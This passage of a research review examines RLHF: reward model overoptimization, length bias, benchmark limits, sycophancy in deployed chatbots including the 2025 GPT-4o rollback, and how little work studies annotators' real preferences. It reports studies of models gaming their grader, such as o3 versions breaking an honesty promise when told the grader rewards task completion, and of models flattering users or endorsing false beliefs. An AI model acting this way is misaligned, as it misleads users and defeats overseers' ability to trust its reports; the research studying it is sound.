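In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. They then made the labels noisier by drawing them at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The same pattern appeared, although the formula fit slightly less well.

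That is fairly reassuring about annotators who waver between close answers, but not about mistakes most annotators share, because these do not average out. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and list testing with human preferences as future work.

### Length as a shortcut

Reward models can score longer answers higher even when they are no better, partly because length is much easier to detect than useful information. A policy trained on such scores may produce longer answers that contain no more information. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, policies produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

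A preference for length can also come from the annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that length and level of detail were the most common likely cause of disagreement among annotators, which suggests that some people do want longer answers. A reward model that favors length might therefore have learned what annotators want, their lazy habit of picking longer answers, or a pattern that doesn't match their preferences. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues shortened are a clear example of such a mismatch, because people preferred the shorter versions more often than the reward model did.

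*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the trained policies improved and then got worse, a pattern that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described. Smaller models relied more on length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length is probably only one of several features that training can exploit, so penalizing it may lead training to exploit the others instead.

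### What benchmarks can predict

Training a policy with every available reward model would take a lot of computation, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and passes if the right one gets the highest score. Guessing would give 25% on these questions, and the best reward model scored 84.1% overall. Another part of the benchmark uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly favoring red over green.

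Malik and colleagues chose tasks with right and wrong answers because choices between acceptable answers are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can recognize mistakes, but not that it has learned its annotators' views on contested questions, where the first link is most doubtful.

The benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in some uses. In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

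Benchmark scores were less reliable at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same model each time. The lowest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had usually been built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model and apply it to their own model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

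### Why equally accurate reward models differ

A benchmark counts how often a reward model ranks answers correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores and on which answers the policy is likely to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed this mathematically. In the simplest case, with one prompt and no similarities between answers, the strength with which training pushes the policy toward an answer $y$ is:

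$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y)-\bar r\,\bigr]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, found that how well a reward model works in RLHF depends on both its accuracy and how widely it spreads its scores. The term in brackets helps to explain why. Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both rank the answers in the same order, but by this formula the second pushes the policy only a hundredth as hard.

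The formula also implies that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer. It also usually doesn't matter whether a bad answer's score is somewhat too low or far too low, since the policy moves away from the answer either way.

An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 50% of the time, a bad one 49% and an excellent one 1%, and the correct rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.26, so the push toward the mediocre answer is $0.5\times0.24=0.12$, while the push toward the excellent one is only $0.01\times0.74=0.0074$. Training mostly makes the mediocre answer more common, and Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, and training makes the mediocre answer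 less common and the excellent one more common.

This means that no single accuracy figure can measure how good a reward model is. Inaccurate reward models still aren't desirable, because the same mistake could do harm with a policy that started out differently. When Shang and colleagues gave more weight to errors that were harmful according to their theory, the resulting scores usually predicted the performance of trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

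### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored almost the same on three benchmarks (74.7 and 74.1, 88.5 and 87.9, and 65.1 and 65.2). The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each one. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on tests of science, coding and following instructions, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

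Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written reasoning. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge compares a kind answer with a cold one. The judge correctly picks the kind answer, but explains that the bulleted list makes that answer easier to read. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write more lists without showing more sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

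Two judges are too few to prove that bad reasoning caused the decline, especially since they differed in size and training. The measurement also relied on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, both to write the reference reasons and to decide whether a judge's reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro scored best, as expected, since it was compared with its own reasoning. A judge's written explanation also may not describe what led to its choice.

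The researchers also tried training judges on the reasons they gave for their choices. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its share of badly reasoned correct choices on the first benchmark from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the choice and the reasons were right lowered the share to 29%, with slightly better accuracy. Policies trained with judges rewarded for both also improved. This suggests that choices alone, even correct ones, provide a limited training signal.

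### Keeping the reward model up to date

Since overoptimization comes largely from unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as Anthropic did about once a week. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If retraining divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, the gain in gold score increases by $\beta d\log k$. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, retraining once at the halfway point would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 3.03. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as effective as the first and that the distances add up.

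Fresh comparisons cost money and time. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reused the old ones. Their method retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight is:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

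The method gives a pair of answers more weight in the reward model's training if the policy has become more likely to write them, and less if it has become less likely. If each answer is now three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. The reward model therefore focuses on the comparisons most relevant to the policy's current behavior. In tests on summarization and chatbot answers, the method produced better policies than standard PPO and DPO.

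Ackermann and colleagues also showed why more comparisons of the starting model's answers may not be enough. If a reward model can only approximate people's preferences, the best approximation for the starting model's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers, even with unlimited comparisons. Reweighting the old comparisons also has limits, because a few of them may get most of the weight if the policy has moved far away, and no weighting can supply judgments about a kind of answer that nobody compared.

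In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

None of these methods corrects the labels. Weekly retraining with hurried annotators fits the reward model to recent but still hurried judgments, and reweighting gives some of the existing errors more influence.

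### Policies that follow the grader

Even with an accurate reward model, a policy might not learn what its developers intended. It could learn honesty as a goal, or it could learn to do whatever it predicts will be rewarded. Both kinds of policy behave identically as long as honesty is rewarded, so developers can't use high scores to distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents indicated that the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they indicated the reverse. The researchers used training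 documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader thus shifted the rate by 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the later one.

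A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the documents described programming style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training. Another experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

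The o3 run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these figures do not measure the effect of RLHF on human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly to cover reward models, automatic tests and systems that monitor a deployed model. They also expect a model's tendency to reason about graders to depend on the situation. It might do so during a long coding task that resembles its training, but in an ordinary chat rely on simpler habits about what satisfies users.

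## Evidence from deployed chatbots: user approval and sycophancy

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users had liked the new version in trials, but four days later the company started withdrawing it because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues had already shown a related problem in the laboratory, where training raised approval without making answers correct more often.

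### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode twice within a week, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's training still followed the same stages as InstructGPT's, but the reward now combined many signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it.

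The April update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

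Chatbot users know what they meant by a request and often need the answer, so they are more likely than annotators to have a real preference, as the first link requires. The second link is weaker, because a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked the answer's accuracy, speed or praise, and the user usually has no other answer to compare it with.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on stored prompts generally looked good. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. This is some evidence for the third link, since training had apparently captured what users approve of and made the model produce more of it. In ordinary overoptimization, people's approval would have fallen while the reward rose. However, the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training,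 so it was a weak check.

Some expert testers at OpenAI said that the model "felt" slightly off. They knew the company's rules for model behavior well, so they judged the model by a standard that users don't apply when they give a quick rating. But their hands-on testing did not specifically cover sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. None of OpenAI's other pre-release tests measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company followed the users' ratings rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

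OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users in the trial apparently preferred the new answers when they rated them. OpenAI did not report whether any of them later changed their minds. If they did, their ratings had not expressed a lasting preference, and the first link is in doubt. If they didn't, all three links may have held even though OpenAI considered the resulting model unsafe for some users. Someone about to quit a job in anger may sincerely prefer the answer that encourages them to quit, and may still prefer it a week later, without being better off for it. The episode therefore tests whether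 approval is the right target as well as whether developers can measure it.

OpenAI concluded that approval at the moment of rating was not enough. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

### Why annotators reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had warned of this problem two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

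To see whether annotators had encouraged such behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

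Annotators can reward agreement without wanting flattery. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who held one of these misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's belief, so they had no feelings to protect, but they also couldn't look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. There is a problem with the first link for crowdworkers who couldn't tell which answer was true, because they had no informed preference to report. Others may have wanted the true answer but mistaken good writing for accuracy, which is a problem with the second link.

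The reward model used for Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored persuasive answers that agreed with a misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections higher when they included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096.

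When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same reward model favored sycophancy less. Its scores could evidently reflect truthfulness to some extent but did not give it enough weight by default. Optimizing answers for a higher score had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, though scoring them with the added request worked better. Claude 2 gave biased feedback on users' work more often as its reinforcement learning progressed, but it already showed some sycophancy before that stage began.

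### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by:

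$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees, so a model that gives the correct facts high probability is fairly safe from it.

A slight preference for agreement among annotators can make a model much more likely to agree with users. Suppose annotators choose agreement over correction 56% of the time, which is about as large as the biggest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11, so a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree about 74% of the time. Real training only approximates the optimal policy, so the actual shift could be much smaller.

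With a strong KL penalty, training favors whichever kind of answer scores higher on average, but with a weak one, a few very high scores can reverse that result. Suppose 10% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0, while every correction scores 0.5. Corrections score higher on average (0.5 against 0.3), and training with $\beta$ at 10 makes agreement slightly rarer. With $\beta$ at 1, training makes agreement more common because it greatly raises the probability of the few agreeing answers that score 3.

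The score gap comes from the annotators' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. This can fail even when annotators favor agreement in most pairs. If they choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are negative, and correcting answers score higher on average. If the model fits their choices only roughly, the average preference for agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

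Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice by having public reward models score answers to prompts that contained a user's mistake. Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

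Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty of $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. In the first example the penalty is 0.24 points, which returns agreement to 20%. They proved that the correction keeps the trained policy from agreeing more often than the starting model did while changing the policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. It does not reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model. It also requires a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and a policy might learn to evade detection. The researchers did not train a model with the correction.

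They also conjecture, without testing it, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own requests, as Anthropic's annotators did in 2022. Letting people judge answers to their own questions may therefore make their preferences both clearer and more biased.

### How much comes from preference training

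Recent studies of open models suggest that human comparisons are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, larger models that had themselves been trained on preferences wrote much of the fine-tuning text, so human approval may have shaped the small models indirectly.

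The origin of sycophancy also seems to depend on its kind. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Models that had only been pretrained already moved toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training changed its answer more often after such objections, although that training included supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences.

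### Sycophancy in 2026 models

The crudest forms of sycophancy have become rare. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found rates at or near 0% for recent models in small tests of simple false premises and unsupported objections, and attributes this to the tests having become too easy.

Results are very different in longer conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who sends five messages, often pressing for a favored answer by insisting or appealing to feelings. Another language model judged the replies of eight assistants that were current in September 2026. Failure rates ranged from 26% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. In 94% of the failures the judge cited, the problem came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss it. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy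 and favored ones that a DeepSeek model had failed, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet it.

Instructions to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate from 64% to 7%. But in a separate set of scenarios about responding to feelings, the same instructions raised its failure rate from 5.5% to 42%, mostly because it ignored or misrepresented what users had shared. A prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 25% without making the model colder. Gemini could evidently resist pressure much better than it did by default.

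Sycophancy shows little sign of a general decline. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same requests for advice, each indicating which way the user was leaning. Overall, every model gave more arguments for that direction than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The study measures one-sided advice, which can be entirely true. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

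Users may not want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that user approval always favors more flattery. The GPT-4o trial may have had a different result because the update also changed other things, or because people want something else from a chatbot when they discuss their personal lives.

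### Wide adoption and private data

Chatbots trained partly on human judgments have also been very popular. By 2026, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, twice as many as during the GPT-4o episode. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but still improved people's accuracy on questions with a correct answer. It also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart.

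People probably wouldn't keep using assistants whose answers regularly disappointed them. When they can easily judge the result, as with a rewritten email, the three links together probably work well enough. Adoption is weaker evidence about medical advice or political balance, where a user may never discover that an answer was wrong. Some of the success also comes from pretraining and from rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval.

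Neither the success nor the failure can show which link is strong or weak. A new version of ChatGPT combines many small changes and several reward signals, and OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how these interacted in the April 2025 version. It did not publish the ratings, the weight it gave them or the results of the user trial. To test each link separately, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs-up signal, have people check the rated answers carefully, and ask the original users a week later whether they still liked the answers. Outside researchers have neither the ratings nor the models to do this.

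## Where research and laboratory effort has gone along the chain

Ghafouri and colleagues say at the start of their paper that the question of whether annotations reflect genuine preferences has received "less systematic attention" than reward models, aggregation and training algorithms. By the end, they say it has received "almost no effort". The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second leaves out a fair amount of work on annotators and their data. Little of that work, however, addresses whether the annotators had preferences.

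Ghafouri and colleagues give no figures for either version. Counting RLHF papers by the stage they study would test both directly, but no such count seems to be available, so the evidence is indirect.

### Signs of an imbalance

Others have made similar complaints. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed that many researchers had worked on new algorithms for learning from comparisons, but relatively few had examined the datasets. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a review of AI companies' documentation, wrote that optimization had received considerable attention while the rest of the process remained opaque. But researchers often introduce a paper by saying that others have neglected its subject, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

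Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians has separate sections on training with a reward model, training without one, statistical challenges, extensions, and benchmarks and software. They introduce reward learning by stating that for every prompt and response "there is an unobserved reward", so they assume the first link in the chain. They describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another, but they treat these as difficulties in estimating the reward, not as reasons to doubt that it exists. A survey for statisticians would naturally concentrate on estimation, so this is only weak evidence about the field as a whole.

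The evidence on how researchers report annotation is better. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published at leading language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers cover all kinds of human annotation, not just RLHF. They used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks. On a sample that people had also labeled, the model matched the answers those people agreed on 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

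| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report where their annotators came from and how much work they did, but not what they were told to do. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge whether the task measured what the researchers wanted, which is the second link in the chain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a missing detail doesn't mean the researchers skipped that step. They also found that papers using people to evaluate models reported less than papers building datasets. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, the year the conferences introduced a checklist meant to encourage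 it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so the true reporting rates may be lower.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers had raised doubts about the first two links well before Ghafouri and colleagues did. Casper and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 250 papers in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, one of the main surveys of the method's flaws. They sorted the problems into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They also listed details of RLHF training that companies should disclose, for example to auditors.

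Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, had called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Casper and colleagues argued that RLHF had instead undergone "capabilities capture", meaning that its effect on what models can do had become more prominent than its effect on safety.

In the same year, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick traced the history of RLHF through philosophy, economics, control theory and reinforcement learning. As Lambert summarizes the argument, RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although they are different things. A cost in control theory is physical and measurable, such as the fuel a rocket burns. A reward in reinforcement learning is a number to maximize. A preference belongs to a person, depends on context and may change. The mathematical guarantees of reinforcement learning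 assume a fixed, known reward, so they don't carry over to RLHF even though it uses the same algorithms.

This directly challenges the first link, so "almost no effort" is an exaggeration. But both papers reviewed existing ideas and evidence. Finding out how often annotators lack a preference requires going back to annotators, which hardly anyone has done.

### Better models of the same choices

Much of the work on the third link addresses the gap between predicting choices and improving a policy. Because of this gap, Lambert calls accuracy on reward model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". This work includes the research on overoptimization, retraining and harmful errors, and some of the research on Direct Preference Optimization. Researchers can do all of it without examining where the choices came from.

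Work on plural preferences comes closer to the first link because it accounts for disagreement. Some researchers train a reward model to predict a range of scores, some combine votes in new ways, and some fit a separate model to each person. Ghafouri and colleagues object that these methods still assume every response is a preference.

Personalization partly answers this objection. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a few examples from each annotator in the Community Alignment dataset to estimate how much that person cared about certain features of an answer. This improved predictions of the same person's other choices. Earlier choices would not have helped if annotators had chosen at random, so something about these annotators was stable, at least while they worked on the project. It could still have been a shortcut, since someone who always picks the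 answer with bullet points is easy to predict whether or not they care about bullet points.

### Research on the comparisons themselves

The smaller body of work on preference data asks several different questions, and few of them are about whether a preference exists.

Shen and colleagues compared four public preference datasets to learn what makes one better than another for training reward models. Their reward models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Those trained on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset scored higher on a general benchmark than those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's 2022 data. The researchers concluded that a dataset's content may matter more than its size. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments made by a language model, so research on preference data does not always study human preferences.

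They also reversed 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while their predictions moved toward 50%. On UltraFeedback, calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the reward model looked better by this measure after they corrupted its training data. This fits Wu's finding that accuracy hides much of the damage from bad labels, and it means that calibration error, another common check, can hide it too.

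Other researchers have looked for ways to get better work from annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both report that the noise rate in preference data often exceeds 20%, but they cite the same four earlier papers for this, so they are not independent evidence. Both also point out that traditional quality checks work badly for preferences. The second paper explains that annotators differ from one another and that there is often no correct answer to check them against. Golden questions are items with a known answer, mixed in with the rest to see whether annotators are paying attention. They can catch careless annotators, but a question on which people reasonably disagree, such as one about political balance, cannot serve as a golden question, so the check works best where the first link is least in doubt.

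In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in the data. Five researchers labeled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dataset using categories drawn from philosophy and ethics. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for only 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the rest of Anthropic's data and to two other datasets, where information and knowledge again dominated.

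These percentages describe what the conversations were about, not whether annotators value information more than justice. Obi and colleagues counted the rejected answers in Anthropic's data along with the preferred ones. From a second dataset, of web-based answers to questions, they used the first answer in each pair whether or not people had preferred it. Their third dataset consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The percentages still matter because a reward model trained on few examples involving rights will have little basis for scoring an answer about them.

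Movva and colleagues distinguished the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, the dataset cannot show whether anyone prefers a religious one. The researchers trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using a few of 32 possible features, then had a language model put each feature into words. They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. When used to predict annotators' choices, the features gave 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model gave. They also matched 60% of the reasons annotators had written for their choices, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

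Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and the answers to a question differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would engage with the subject. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers differed more in content. PRISM therefore gave participants fewer opportunities to express their values, even if those values were as clear as the values of participants in Community Alignment.

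The datasets also conflicted. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The two datasets came from different people answering different questions. LMArena visitors pick the answer they like, while Anthropic's harmlessness annotators had to pick the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one. Developers often combine such datasets, which creates the kind of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues described.

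Movva and colleagues corrected LMArena visitors' choices that favored harmful answers, which raised results on the safety part of a reward model benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. This makes sense for a developer who wants a safer model, but it doesn't correct a measurement error, because the visitors may well have wanted the harmful answers. The developer has decided to override their preferences. In Coyne's terms, the choices then count only as far as they extend the designers' own judgment.

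Developers can learn a good deal from these studies about what is in their data. The studies don't show whether the same people would make the same choices again, though the personalization work offers indirect evidence.

### Why the later stages attract more work

A researcher with a new training algorithm can download a dataset, train a model and report a benchmark score without dealing with an annotator. By 2024, people had downloaded Anthropic's data at least 109,200 times and used it to train or fine-tune more than 156 models, according to Obi and colleagues. All of those projects drew on the same judgments from 2022, and a researcher who doubted them could not easily have asked the annotators again.

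Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same item twice. The lack of repeated judgments makes the first link hard to study after the fact, but it only partly explains why the link has been studied so little, because the datasets' designers could have included repeated items if the question had seemed important.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Contracts with data companies often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Annotator instructions can run to many pages, and outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT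 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online.

Annotation is also expensive. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. Developers often throw out much of the early data while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. They also want comparisons of answers from their current models. A team with six weeks and a fixed budget would rather pay for new comparisons than have old ones labeled again.

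However, cost does not explain why the cheapest checks are so rare. Repeating 5% of the items would add about $25,000 to a $500,000 contract if the repeats cost the same as the originals, which is modest for a project that expects to discard part of what it buys. The check would still work if the repeated answers came from an older model, since its purpose is to test the annotators.

A better explanation is probably the lack of a proven benefit, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A new algorithm that raises a benchmark score by two points has an obvious use, but a retest might only show that some of the data a team has already paid for is worthless. A team that judges its data by accuracy may never see a reason to run one. Lambert adds that the purpose of RLHF has shifted from matching human preferences to making models more effective. A team with the second goal need only care whether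 annotators really hold the preferences they record if the answer affects the product.

### What companies disclose

Companies may test their annotators more carefully than they report, but their published documents contain little evidence either way. Chalkidis reviewed the documents for six families of models, asking ten questions, including who chose the objectives, how the company selected annotators and how many comparisons it collected. The documents cover models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 4, both released in 2025, but most of the detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

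| Models | What the documents say about human comparisons | What they say about annotators |
|---|---|---|
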